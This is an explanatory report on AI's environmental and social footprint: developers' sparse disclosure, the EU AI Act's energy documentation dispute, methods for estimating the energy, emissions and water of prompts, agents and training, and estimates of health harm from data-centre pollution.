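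The average score on the index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. The two scores are hard to compare because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, many of the others became stricter, and the number of companies that sent in their own reports fell from fourteen to seven. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from the university's institute for human-centred AI, also records a decline in transparency in 2025, but it appears to rely on the same index. AI21 Labs is a clearer example of the decline, since it disclosed its model's energy use and emissions in 2024 and stopped doing so in 2025. In Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, the index team argue that this lack of disclosure matters more now that data centres are straining the grid and helping to push up electricity prices.

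The index covers models from the first half of 2025, and the system cards of autumn 2026 would score little better. On Reuel and colleagues' scale, Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 would probably get 0 for environmental costs, and its two sentences about data workers might get a 1. The data and training section of OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra would get 0 on both subjects.

### Can't measure or won't publish?

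To find out why developers report so little, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people who build or evaluate models. Five worked at for-profit companies, two at non-profits, two at universities and one at a civil society organisation. The team recruited them through its own contacts and those of the interviewees, and kept them anonymous. The sample is small and probably sympathetic to the researchers. The interviews can suggest motives, but they can't establish why a particular company left out a particular number.

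One interviewee from a for-profit company said that the environment "has become a touchy subject" and that companies report nothing because they don't want to look bad. Another said that developers often run such evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Sensitive content, such as hate speech, gets far more attention than the other subjects, which a university researcher attributed to concern about reputation. Corporate risk departments already understand the risk of a customer seeing a toxic answer.

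Reuel and colleagues conclude that the gaps have different causes. They think developers rarely report on privacy and data labour because reliable methods don't exist. Environmental reporting was common a few years ago and then declined, so developers must be able to do it but have given it a lower priority.

The distinction is useful, but labour probably belongs on the other side of it. Some harms to data workers are hard to measure. Nobody has a good way to tell how much of a moderator's depression two years later comes from the videos. But the hourly rate, the number of workers, the countries they live in and whether they can see a counsellor are recorded in contracts and invoices. The developer may have to ask its contractor for these facts, but it doesn't need new methods to measure them. Google's full score for PaLM 2 also suggests that a developer can report on labour in detail when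 it wants to.

Developers also have only some of the data on their environmental impact. A developer knows roughly how many chips it used and for how long, but it may not know how much water the cooling took, and it can't easily find out what the factory emitted in making the chips. A non-profit developer that rents its computing told the interviewers that some providers, for competitive reasons, "will not tell you the zip code of their data center". Without the location, which the provider knows but withholds, the developer can't tell whether the electricity came from a coal plant or a dam.

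Developers also have a respectable reason to withhold a figure they have. Electricity use reveals roughly how much computing went into a model, and so what it cost and perhaps how the developer made it. Wan and colleagues think companies may treat this as a competitive secret. This reason is fairly strong for a single training run but weaker for a company's annual total, which covers many models, experiments and customers. The argument also does not explain why developers leave out pay and counselling.

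Some developers now publish the footprint of an average request instead. This figure doesn't reveal what they keep secret, but it leaves out training. Readers also can't calculate a total from it because, as Wan and colleagues found, no company gives detailed statistics on how much people use its main model.

If a developer reports nothing about bias, a graduate student with a laptop can still test the model with ten thousand prompts and publish the results, but no amount of prompting will reveal what the labellers earned or which power station supplied the training run. The public therefore depends most on developers' own reports for harms that occur outside a model's answers, and on that evidence, developers disclose almost nothing about these harms.

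### What incident databases can record

A developer might defend its priorities by pointing to the harms that have happened. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for this defence in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*. They downloaded 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face in July 2024 and compared the risks in them with those in the MIT Risk Repository and the AI Incident Database. The repository lists 967 risks that researchers have named in 43 frameworks, and the database then held 869 incidents, mostly from news reports.

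Only 14% of the cards had any section on risks, down from 17% in 2022, and about 85% of those sections had no real content. In most cases, the developer had left the template's instructions in place. Many of these cards come from people who adapt an existing model and copy its documentation, so they are better evidence of everyday practice than of what the largest companies do.

Rao and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o, to extract the risks and sort them into seven categories, then checked samples by hand. Socioeconomic and environmental harms made up less than 2% of the risks that developers mentioned, 18% of those that researchers named, and 4% of the recorded incidents (about 35 cases). This category also includes inequality, worse jobs and the concentration of power. Environmental harm alone made up about 3% of the researchers' list and at most 0.3% of the developers'.

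Developers wrote mostly about bias and toxic content (44%) and models that fail or perform badly (37%). These two categories also account for just over half of the recorded incidents. Judging by these numbers, developers seem practical in worrying about what tends to go wrong, while researchers seem rather preoccupied with harms that seldom occur.

That reading relies on the database being a fair sample of harm, which it almost certainly isn't for slow harms. An incident needs a date, an AI system to blame, and a victim or failure that a journalist can describe. One entry concerns a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear spray and injured several workers. Han and colleagues estimate that 1,300 people a year might die early from data-centre pollution, but nobody could name any of them, because the number comes from a statistical model of how many people would have lived longer in cleaner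 air. Newspapers can't report these individual deaths, so volunteers can't submit them to the database. Rao and colleagues make a similar point about systemic harms in general, which take longer to appear and are harder to trace.

The database's scope is another obstacle, because it collects cases in which an AI system caused harm or failed. A gas turbine beside a data centre is not an AI system, and it may be working perfectly. Even if reporters covered it every week, a database editor could reasonably exclude the story. Much the same boundary keeps pollution out of the companies' safety frameworks.

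The gap between 4% and 18% doesn't measure how much the database misses, though, because both figures are shares of a list. The researchers' share reflects how often a concern appears in academic frameworks, many of which borrow from one another. The environmental share of incidents also depends on what else is recorded, so a wave of deepfake scams would lower it even if environmental harm stayed the same. The lists also ignore the size of each harm. An image search that showed a Barbie doll as the first female chief executive counts as one incident, and so would a polluted aquifer. The comparison does show that a low count in an incident database is no evidence that a slow harm is small. A developer would need measurements to establish that, and the audits found that developers rarely publish any.

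### The European duty to document energy use

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation and keep it up to date. Annex XI lists what the documentation must contain, including the model's known or estimated energy consumption. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur explains in *Energy and resource efficiency* that a developer that doesn't know the figure may estimate it from the computing resources it used. The Annex doesn't require developers to report water use, carbon emissions or the pay of data workers.

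The duty is also narrower than the European Parliament wanted. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024), a legal analysis, traces how the Act's environmental provisions weakened between the Parliament's position of June 2023 and the final text. The provisions on risk assessment and on the energy that models use in everyday operation weakened most.

The public doesn't get to see the energy figure either. A developer must give its technical documentation to the EU's AI Office or a national authority on request. Companies that build products on the model receive a separate, shorter set of information under Annex XII, which doesn't include energy use. Models with free and open licences are exempt from both requirements, unless they pose systemic risk. So a hospital choosing between two AI services can't compare their energy use, and neither can a town deciding whether to accept a data centre. Confidentiality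 does address developers' concerns about trade secrets, so they have less reason to withhold the figure from the authorities.

The dispute since then has been about missing data. Under the documentation form in the voluntary Code of Practice, a developer may omit an energy figure if it can't make an estimate because a supplier of computing or hardware hasn't provided critical information. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who had followed the Act through the legislature, objected as soon as the final Code came out. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU lawmaker slams AI Act's code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'*, reports his view that the exemption violates the Act.

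Lagodinsky seems to have the stronger argument. The Act already allows a developer that lacks the energy figure to estimate it from the computing it used. The item just before energy in Annex XI requires the developer to document that computing, along with the training time. For example, a company that rents 20,000 chips for 60 days uses 28.8 million chip-hours. If it assumes that each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, it would estimate about 43 million kilowatt-hours. The true figure might be a fifth higher or lower, but an official would still know whether the run used as much electricity as a village or a city.

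The exemption makes more sense for a small customer of a cloud company than for the firms that train the largest models. A small customer may buy computing as a finished service and never learn which chips did the work, and a made-up number in an official file could be worse than a blank. The largest firms negotiate for particular chips by the tens of thousands. A rule that let developers give a wide range and explain it would also have covered the difficult cases.

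Lagodinsky asked the European Commission to correct the Code. The Commission replied that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate. In October, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application* that Lagodinsky had then taken the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Lagodinsky argued that the exemption made the transparency duty unenforceable.

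The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* sets out her two main questions to the Commission: why it thought it had no power to assess individual parts of the Code, and how it would decide whether to approve the Code by an implementing act, a formal decision that would give the Code general validity across the EU.

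The first question matters beyond energy because, if the Commission can only accept or reject a code as a whole, a code that is good on most points can include a clause that conflicts with the law, and nobody has an easy way to remove it. The clause can't change the law, so a developer that leaves the energy figure blank may be following the Code while breaking the Act. But the Code exists to show developers how to comply, so the AI Office seems very unlikely to fine a company for filling in the form as instructed.

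Anjinho closed the inquiry on 8 October 2026. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) announced the outcome. The office can do little more than encourage, since it can criticise and recommend but can't rewrite a code or order the Commission to do so.

The Commission is also working on how to measure AI's energy use. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* describes a study of both training and everyday use that may lead to a public label for energy and emissions. The Act also provides for voluntary codes of conduct on environmental sustainability, with clear objectives and indicators to track them. None of these codes existed when the law firm White & Case wrote *Energy efficiency requirements under the EU AI Act*.

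### Reports to investors

A company that sells shares in the United States has to describe the risks that matter to its business, but this doesn't require it to publish its environmental footprint. The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a climate disclosure rule in March 2024, suspended it within weeks and stopped defending it in court a year later. Without such a rule, a prospectus has to cover climate and energy only as far as they are material to investors. An electricity shortage that could delay a new data centre would usually qualify, but the effect of the data centre's generators on the neighbours might appear only as a risk of lawsuits or lost permits.

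California has gone further with SB 253, a 2023 law on corporate emissions that is separate from SB 53, the state's law on catastrophic AI risks. SB 253 requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue to publish their greenhouse gas emissions, although business groups have challenged it in court. Under the law, companies start in 2026 by reporting emissions from the fuel they burn and the electricity they buy, and add emissions from their suppliers in 2027. When a developer rents its computing, emissions from the data centres generally count as supplier emissions, so its first report could be accurate and still leave out nearly all the emissions from training and running its models.

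## How much energy, carbon and water to attribute to a model

A developer that wants to publish a model's footprint first has to set an accounting boundary, which determines what counts as part of the model's impact. It could count only the electricity its chips use while they answer questions, or it could add cooling, spare machines, training, abandoned experiments, the manufacture of the chips and the water that power stations evaporate. Published estimates for a single question to a chatbot have differed more than tenfold, largely because researchers chose different boundaries and tested models under different conditions.

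### From the chip to the power station

The most detailed measurement from inside a large developer comes from Google. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) reported that the median text prompt to the Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) in May 2025, about as much as a television uses in nine seconds. They metered the machines that serve Gemini and divided the total energy by the number of prompts. They all work at Google, and nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement, but they explain what it includes.

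Google's AI chips used 0.14 Wh per prompt. The ordinary processors and memory supporting them used another 0.06 Wh, and machines kept idle for traffic surges used 0.02 Wh. Cooling and power conversion accounted for the remaining 0.02 Wh.

Engineers describe that overhead with a ratio called power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is all the electricity a data centre uses divided by the part that reaches its computers. Google's average is 1.09. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* gives a world average of 1.58 for 2023, so the same computing in an average data centre would take about 45% more electricity. The rest of the calculation is simple:

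- Site electricity = the computers' electricity × PUE
- Operational emissions = site electricity × emissions per kilowatt-hour
- Total emissions = operational emissions + a share of embodied emissions
- Cooling water = the computers' electricity × litres of water per kilowatt-hour

Operational emissions come from running the machines. Embodied emissions come from mining the materials and making and transporting the hardware. Accountants spread these over the hardware's working life. For the median Gemini prompt, electricity accounts for 0.023 grams of carbon dioxide. Hardware, plus the fuel that Google burns itself, adds 0.010 grams, for a total that Google rounds to 0.03. Google's data centres consume 1.15 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, so the prompt uses about 0.26 millilitres, or five drops.

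The figure also depends heavily on the measurement boundary. When Elsworth and colleagues counted only the AI chips in the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres, it fell to 0.10 Wh. Many earlier studies used a similarly narrow boundary.

### Which electricity counts

The emissions attributed to a model depend on how the company accounts for its electricity. Under location-based accounting, it uses the average emissions of the grid where its data centre stands. Under market-based accounting, it uses the emissions of the electricity it has contracted to buy, so a contract with a wind farm can cancel out the emissions of a grid that runs on coal. Google's electricity emissions in 2024 were 345 grams per kilowatt-hour by the location-based method and 94 by the market-based method. Elsworth and colleagues used the market-based figure. Using the location-based figure would nearly triple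 their estimate for the median prompt, to about 0.09 grams.

Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation by Omission*, argue for making location-based figures mandatory, because renewable energy certificates let companies report much less than the grid emits on their behalf. Defenders of market-based accounting, which counts these certificates, usually say that it rewards companies for paying for clean power. Bistline and colleagues (2026), who wrote *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* for Watershed, a company that sells carbon-accounting software, recommend publishing both figures. They also warn that a provider could assign all its clean electricity to one product on paper, bringing that product's reported emissions close to zero without buying any more clean electricity. For a figure attached to a particular model, the location-based number seems the better one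 to put first, since the market-based number mostly reflects the company's purchasing.

Where a model is trained makes a large difference to its emissions. In the training figures that Luccioni and colleagues collected, GPT-3 used about two and a half times as much electricity as BLOOM, but its emissions were about 18 times higher. Researchers trained BLOOM, an open model, in France, where most electricity is nuclear.

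Most studies use average emissions, meaning a grid's total emissions divided by the electricity it supplies. Marginal emissions are those from the extra generation needed to supply a new customer. Suppose a developer puts a data centre in a region that runs mostly on hydropower, and the utility builds a gas plant to meet the new demand. The average stays low, but the data centre's long-run marginal emissions are those of the gas plant. Bistline and colleagues think the long-run marginal rate may suit AI better in theory, because data centres are now large enough to influence which power stations get built. Few people use it, partly because it requires guessing what would have happened without the data centre.

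Grid averages also leave out on-site generators. According to Bistline and colleagues, roughly 30% of planned US data-centre capacity has plans for on-site generation, nearly three-quarters of it from natural gas. A developer that applied the regional average to such a site would be using the wrong figure. Exhaust from the gas generators would also reach people living nearby.

### A billion prompts a day

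At 0.24 Wh each, a billion prompts a day would use about 88 gigawatt-hours a year. A site that draws one gigawatt continuously uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours a year, so the prompts would account for about 1% of its use. Each year they would also consume about 95 million litres of cooling water and cause about 12,000 tonnes of emissions by Google's market-based method, or 34,000 tonnes by the location-based method.

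This is a fair illustration but a poor estimate, because multiplying a median by the number of prompts doesn't give the total. Google chose the median because a small number of prompts use far more energy than the rest and would pull up the average. That makes sense for describing typical use, but a total has to include those prompts. Google also calculates its "median" in an unusual way. It ranks its models by average energy per prompt, finds the one that serves the middle prompt, and reports that model's average, so the published figure wouldn't change even if the most energy-intensive models used ten times as much energy.

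Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), all Microsoft employees, give some idea of the gap in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*. They simulated large open models on servers with Nvidia's H100 chips. To estimate each query's energy use, they multiplied the server's power by the length of the reply, divided by the speed at which the server produces text, and adjusted for PUE. Across 10,000 runs with different reply lengths, the median query used 0.31 Wh. But a billion queries a day came to 0.73 gigawatt-hours, rather than the 0.31 implied by the median, because long replies raised the average and the team added 31% for networks, spare machines and uneven demand. That is about 270 gigawatt-hours a year, three times the figure from Google's median but still only 3% of the figure for the gigawatt site.

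Estimates of the energy an ordinary question uses agree fairly well. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* puts a typical query at about 0.3 Wh, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has given 0.34 Wh without explaining the method. Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, suggests 0.1 to 0.6 Wh depending on length. The best support from outside the companies is probably the ML.ENERGY benchmark, which Oviedo and colleagues cite. Its researchers measured 0.21 Wh for Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, under realistic conditions, though they counted only the electricity used by the chips.

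Google's figure covers text prompts in the Gemini app, not images, video or the AI that Google runs inside its other products. It also leaves out training, networks outside the data centre and the user's own device. The water figure leaves out the water that power stations evaporate. Some of these omissions hardly matter, but leaving out training might matter.

### Spreading out the cost of training

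A training run happens before anyone uses the model, so an accountant has to divide its emissions among the uses that follow. This requires knowing, among other things, how much computing counts as training, a figure developers rarely publish. The final run is only part of it, since developers also run small trials, tune settings and abandon some attempts. Bistline and colleagues cite an Epoch AI analysis of filings for stock market listings, which found that final runs accounted for a minority of the computing that companies used for research and development.

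The other number is how many tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads or writes) the model will handle before the developer retires it. Bistline and colleagues suggest a default of 10,000 tonnes of training emissions spread over 100 trillion tokens, or 0.1 grams per thousand tokens. A 500-token exchange would then include 0.05 grams from training, which is more than Google's total figure for a prompt. If the model handled ten times as many tokens, training would add only 0.005 grams, and nobody outside the company can tell which figure is closer.

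In one worked example, an imaginary financial firm spends $100,000 a year on a leading model. Training accounts for 32% to 56% of the footprint of that use, depending on how much the model is used over its lifetime. The estimated total also depends on the method. Multiplying the firm's spending by a standard emissions factor gives 13.4 tonnes of emissions, while counting its tokens gives 3.7 to 5.4 tonnes.

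Bistline and colleagues recommend reporting training on a separate line, which is sensible because the developer can then publish a total that doesn't depend on a guess about future use. For distillation, in which a smaller model is trained on a large model's answers, they would attribute the computing that produced those answers to the smaller model and the large model's own training to the large model. This works if the developer reports on both. If the developer never releases the large model, the emissions from training it could be missing from the accounts of every public product.

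The French developer Mistral AI chose a wider boundary in 2025, when it commissioned a life-cycle assessment with the consultancy Carbone 4 and France's environmental agency. Such an assessment adds up environmental impacts from raw materials through manufacture and use to disposal. Elsworth and colleagues give the results for a 400-token reply from Mistral's assistant as 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and 45 millilitres of water. The blog post *How big is a fish?* gives a third result of 0.16 milligrams of antimony equivalent, a standard unit for mineral depletion.

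Mistral's carbon figure is about 35 times Google's, and its water figure about 170 times. This doesn't show that Mistral is 170 times as wasteful, because a life-cycle assessment such as Mistral's normally includes the water that power stations and chip factories use, while Google counted only the water used in its own data centres. The models, the grids and the length of the replies also differ. In a February 2026 blog post, the software developer Simon Willison calls Mistral's report the best data so far but regrets that it doesn't separate training from everyday use. He implies that readers therefore can't tell what accounts for the number.

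### Reasoning, agents and video

Ordinary chat replies are becoming less representative of how people use AI, and reasoning models use much more electricity per question. Oviedo and colleagues estimate 3.91 Wh for queries with a median of 5,000 output tokens, about 13 times their figure for ordinary queries, which have a median of 300. Bistline and colleagues cite Hugging Face tests in which reasoning used about 30 times as much energy on average, and 113 times in the worst case.

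Agents use even more energy. For *The real energy use of agentic AI* (Skeptical Science, 2026), the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of his own logs from Anthropic's coding agent. His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 calls to the model, which processed 3.2 billion tokens. He estimates that this used about 170 kWh, or 150 Wh per prompt, roughly 600 times as much as a median chat prompt.

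The text that Hausfather saw made up 0.4% of those tokens. About 96% came from the agent rereading its own earlier work, which it does at every step. Rereading stored text takes much less energy than processing new text, but outsiders don't know how much less. Hausfather assumed it takes a tenth as much, because Anthropic charges a tenth as much for it. With other assumptions and methods, the total ranged from 70 to 330 kilowatt-hours. He also describes himself as a heavy user. Another user estimated that a median session used 41 watt-hours, compared with about 600 for Hausfather's.

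In September 2026, the Sustainable AI Group published broader estimates, called CLEER, for models whose developers disclose little. Its researchers measured more than 20 open models in over 2,400 test runs, varying the hardware and how servers grouped requests, and used the results to estimate the energy use of closed models such as Claude and GPT. With the same model, a typical agent session used 27 times as much energy as a typical chat session, and a heavy agent session used more than 100 times as much. For the same task, the choice of model could change energy use by a factor of more than 30.

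CLEER's estimates assume that closed models behave like the open ones that stand in for them. For Gemini, which runs on Google's own chips, the group had to start from Google's published figure, so its Gemini estimates aren't an independent check on Google. In about one in five pairs of models the group compared, the cheaper model had the higher estimated energy use. A system card that gives only the cost per task, as Anthropic's does for Claude Fable 5.1, is therefore an unreliable guide to electricity use.

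Video is the least documented of these uses. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, says in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) that video generation, reasoning and agents can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per query as simple text. The reasoning figures above are well below that range, which probably fits video and long agent sessions better.

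| Source | Task | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsworth and colleagues | Median Gemini text prompt | Metering of Google's machines | 0.24 Wh |
| Oviedo and colleagues | Ordinary query | Simulation with open models | 0.31 Wh |
| Oviedo and colleagues | Long reasoning query | Simulation with open models | 3.91 Wh |
| Hausfather | One prompt to a coding agent | Token logs and published energy factors | 150 Wh (60–290) |
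| Sustainable AI Group | Typical agent session | Tests of open models as stand-ins | 27 times a chat session |
| Mistral | 400-token reply | Life-cycle assessment | 1.14 g of carbon dioxide equivalent, 45 mL of water |

It's unclear whether efficiency is keeping up. Google reports that the energy used by its median prompt fell 33-fold in a year, and the IEA thinks energy per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. The Sustainable AI Group found no meaningful relationship between a model's release date and its energy use. These findings are compatible if the energy needed for a fixed task keeps falling while developers use the savings to build models that do more. Google's method also makes sudden falls likely, because the median drops as soon as a smaller model takes over ordinary prompts.

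### Small prompts, large totals

The IEA estimates that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, or 1.7% of the global demand of 28,600 terawatt-hours given in its *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). Data centres' electricity use rose by 17% that year, and by 50% in those that focus on AI. The IEA expects data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030. Their share of electricity use is higher where they cluster. Bistline and colleagues estimate it at about 5% in the US in 2025, and 9% to 17% by 2030.

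Simple chat can't account for much of the electricity that data centres use. According to the IEA, if every conventional web search became a simple AI query, the queries would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1% of what data centres use. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the agency, says the electricity that data centres use today could generate more text than all the world's adults could read in a year.

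Both the small and the large figures can be right because they measure different things. The 485 terawatt-hours cover every kind of computing, not just AI. The AI part includes training, experiments, video, agents, and models that run inside other products without anyone typing a prompt. A few intensive uses can also use more energy than a great many light ones. A million people who used coding agents as much as Hausfather would need about 1.1 terawatt-hours a year, compared with 0.9 for ten billion Gemini prompts a day at the median energy per prompt.

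Estimates of AI's total emissions vary more than estimates of its electricity use. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers Sterman and Turliuk attribute roughly 0.5% of the world's energy-related carbon dioxide to AI and data centres together. That is close to the view of the IEA, which expects data-centre emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes by 2035. The Dutch researcher Alex de Vries-Gao tried to isolate AI's share and, iAfrica reports, estimated it at up to 80 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and about 765 billion litres of water for 2025. According to the Irish Examiner's *AI boom has released same amount of CO2 in 2025*, he worked from technology companies' own reports and complained about how little they contain.

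*The Global Energy and Emissions Footprint of AI Diffusion* (Kolasi and Damiani, 2026) gives much higher figures, 1.1% of global energy demand and 1.2% of greenhouse gas emissions. In 2025, all data centres, whether or not they ran AI, used electricity equal to only about 0.4% of the energy used by the world's consumers. The paper must therefore count much more than data-centre electricity, or convert electricity into energy differently, so its total isn't comparable with the others.

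### A critic's account

*State of AI Climate Impact 2026*, a briefing by climate and energy writer Ketan Joshi, brings together the case that AI is becoming a major polluter (Joshi, 2026). Joshi published it in November, during the UN climate conference. He argues that AI may already emit more over its life cycle than all international aviation, and would far exceed both aviation and shipping if current trends continued.

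Other evidence suggests that the aviation comparison is too high. De Vries-Gao's upper figure for 2025 was a little over 8% of global aviation emissions. International flights cause more than half of aviation emissions, so AI would have to emit roughly six or seven times that figure to overtake them. A year of growth might increase AI's emissions by half. Counting the full life cycle would add hardware manufacturing, but Bistline and colleagues find broad agreement that hardware accounts for less than training and use. Kolasi and Damiani's total, however, would support the claim. Joshi also qualifies the claim with "potentially", which readers of the headline may miss.

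Joshi is more convincing on where new electricity will come from. In a selection of major US data-centre projects, 70% of the power on order is from fossil fuels, 15% is from grids that partly use fossil fuels and 15% is from renewables. The sample isn't random, and some projects may never open. But the breakdown fits the evidence on gas generators, and a per-prompt figure based on last year's clean energy purchases would not reflect the change.

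He is especially critical of Anthropic. He estimates that its planned data centres would emit nearly 20 million tonnes a year, and that the 1.7 gigawatts of generators it agreed to buy in November would emit about 6 million. The second figure is what the generators would emit if they ran at full power all year at about 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, so it is closer to a maximum than a forecast. The IEA calculates that a data centre with on-site gas power needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it uses. On that basis, the generators would emit roughly 3.5 to 4.6 million tonnes a year, which is still a lot for one purchase.

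### Errors in both directions

Luccioni and colleagues trace how poor estimates spread when developers don't publish good ones. One example is the claim that training an AI model emits as much carbon as five cars do in their lifetimes. It comes from a 2019 paper by Emma Strubell (also one of Luccioni's co-authors) and others, which estimated emissions of 284 tonnes for an unusual procedure in which a computer tries out many model designs. The same paper estimated 12 kilograms for an ordinary training job, but the press repeated the five-car comparison. Google researchers later used the company's own data on hardware and electricity and estimated that the procedure's emissions were 88 times lower.

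The five-car figure was therefore far too high for the case it described, but it is too low for many large models today. Luccioni and colleagues report 1,248 tonnes for Google's Gemma models, over four times that figure, and 11,390 tonnes for Meta's Llama 3 family, about forty times.

The claim that a ChatGPT request uses 3 Wh, ten times as much as a Google search, has an even weaker basis. In 2023 the chairman of Google's parent company said that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as a search. A researcher then multiplied the 0.3 Wh per search that Google had published in 2009 by ten. Luccioni and colleagues looked at 100 news articles on ChatGPT's energy use and found that 53 repeated the 3 Wh figure or the tenfold comparison, while only five called for caution.

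Oviedo and colleagues think public estimates have often been 4 to 20 times too high, mainly because researchers ran one request at a time, whereas a commercial server handles many at once and spreads the electricity use across them. Oviedo and colleagues have an interest in lower estimates, but their explanation is sound, and the outside benchmark supports it.

Underestimating is now probably the more common mistake. If a company's staff spend the day running agents and its sustainability team counts each prompt as 0.24 Wh, its estimate could be hundreds of times too low. At that rate, Hausfather's eight weeks of use would have come to 0.3 kWh instead of 170 kWh.

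Even specialists make mistakes with these figures. Bistline and colleagues write that Google cut the energy of a Gemini prompt 47-fold, but Google reported a 33-fold cut in energy and a 47-fold cut in the emissions from its electricity. They also wrongly attribute the 11,390 tonnes to a single model, Llama 3.3, and base their default for training on it. That default may still be too low for a leading model in 2026. The example of 20,000 chips running for 60 days would use 43 million kilowatt-hours and emit about 15,000 tonnes on the average US grid.

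### One person's share

Someone who only chats with a model adds very little to their carbon footprint. Fifty Gemini prompts a day for a year cause less than 2 kilograms of emissions, even with location-based accounting. The average American's footprint is about 18 tonnes, so giving up the chatbot would reduce it by roughly 0.01%. Hausfather's heavy use of agents causes about 370 kilograms a year, which is 2% of that average and about half the carbon dioxide from one return flight between San Francisco and New York.

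That estimate covers only electricity, and training is hard to add. Under Bistline and colleagues' default, Hausfather's share of training would be about 80 kilograms a year if only fresh tokens counted, and about 2 tonnes if every reread token counted in full. The second figure seems implausible because rereading is such a small part of the work, but the paper's formula treats fresh and reread tokens the same. AI is probably still a minor part of a heavy user's footprint, though this is less certain than the 2% figure suggests.

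A developer may have a billion users, so the total can be large even when each person's share is small. The small individual share suggests that asking users to type less would achieve little. Hausfather calculates that running the same work on largely clean electricity would cut his AI emissions by about 90%, but as a user he can't choose the source of that electricity.

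## Who bears the pollution and the costs of data centres

A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount wherever it is emitted, so a single total describes the harm reasonably well. But soot, noise, dry wells and higher electricity bills affect particular people, so a developer could publish accurate national totals for these harms without showing who bears them.

A data centre can do more good than harm in total and still cause distributive harm, which concerns how benefits and burdens are divided. Suppose one is worth $20 a year to each of a million customers and costs each of 1,000 neighbours $5,000 in illness. The benefits come to $20 million and the harm to $5 million, a net gain of $15 million. But the neighbours are still ill, and unless someone compensates them, they bear the cost of other people's benefits.

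Environmental justice is the principle that people should not bear more than their share of pollution because of their race or income, and that they should have a real say in decisions about their air and water. A political movement formed around it in the US in the 1980s, when Black residents of Warren County, North Carolina, protested against a dump for toxic soil. The two requirements need separate evidence because either can be met without the other. For example, an open procedure can still put a power station in a poor district.

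### How a model estimates deaths

Nobody can identify the individual victims of data-centre pollution, so researchers estimate the number of deaths in steps. *Health-Informed Computing* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses COBRA, a screening tool from the US Environmental Protection Agency.

1. Emissions: they work out what share of the electricity in each of 14 grid regions goes to data centres, and assign data centres the same share of the pollution from that region's power stations. They add the data centres' diesel generators, which they assume emit 10% of what their permits allow.
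2. Dispersion: COBRA estimates how much these emissions change the air in every county. This includes fine particles that form in the atmosphere from sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, often hundreds of miles from the chimney.
3. Deaths and illness: it combines the change in each county's air with the number of people who live there and the risks that epidemiologists have measured.
4. Money: it multiplies each death, asthma attack or lost day of school by a standard value and adds up the results.

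If data centres added 0.1 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre to the air of a county where 1,000 people die in a normal year, COBRA's low and high risk estimates would give 0.6 and 1.1 extra deaths a year. The added pollution is about 1% of the US annual limit. The method assumes that fine particles do harm even at low concentrations, which the EPA accepts. This assumption matters a great deal because most of the people in the calculation breathe air that meets the legal standard.

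The money total mostly reflects the value that US agencies place on preventing a death, not a bill that anyone receives. The agencies derive that value largely from how much people want to be paid for taking small risks.

### The estimate of 1,300 deaths a year

Han and colleagues applied the method to all US data centres in 2023 and to two forecasts of their electricity use in 2028:

| Year and scenario | Electricity (terawatt-hours) | Deaths a year | Health cost | Cost per household |
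|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 176 | 433 (320–546) | $6.7 billion | $47 |
| 2028, low growth | 325 | 705 (529–880) | $11.7 billion | $79 |
| 2028, high growth | 580 | 1,262 (947–1,576) | $20.9 billion | $142 |

The widely quoted figure of 1,300 deaths comes from the high-growth scenario. Power stations cause more than 90% of the harm, and diesel generators cause the rest.

The ranges in brackets reflect only the two estimates of risk, not the uncertainty about which power stations will be running. COBRA's forecast for 2028 assumes the regulations of May 2018, so the estimate is too high if coal plants have closed faster than those rules implied, and too low if demand from data centres keeps them open. The Environmental Protection Network, an advocacy group, thinks the real toll will be higher. *The Hidden Health Costs of AI Data Centers*, its report, lists at least 30 federal actions since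 January 2025 that could increase health risks from pollution, but nobody has calculated their combined effect. Han and colleagues also leave out chip factories, and they treat on-site gas plants as too rare to affect the national results, an assumption that is becoming less accurate.

*The Unpaid Toll*, which Caltech announced in December 2024 in *Air Pollution and the Public Health Costs of AI*, is an earlier version of the same paper. It gives nearly the same figures for 2030 as the revision gives for 2028. The two versions are one study, so they are not independent evidence. The revision is more cautious, describing the national effects as modest and warning against using the results to argue for or against a particular project.

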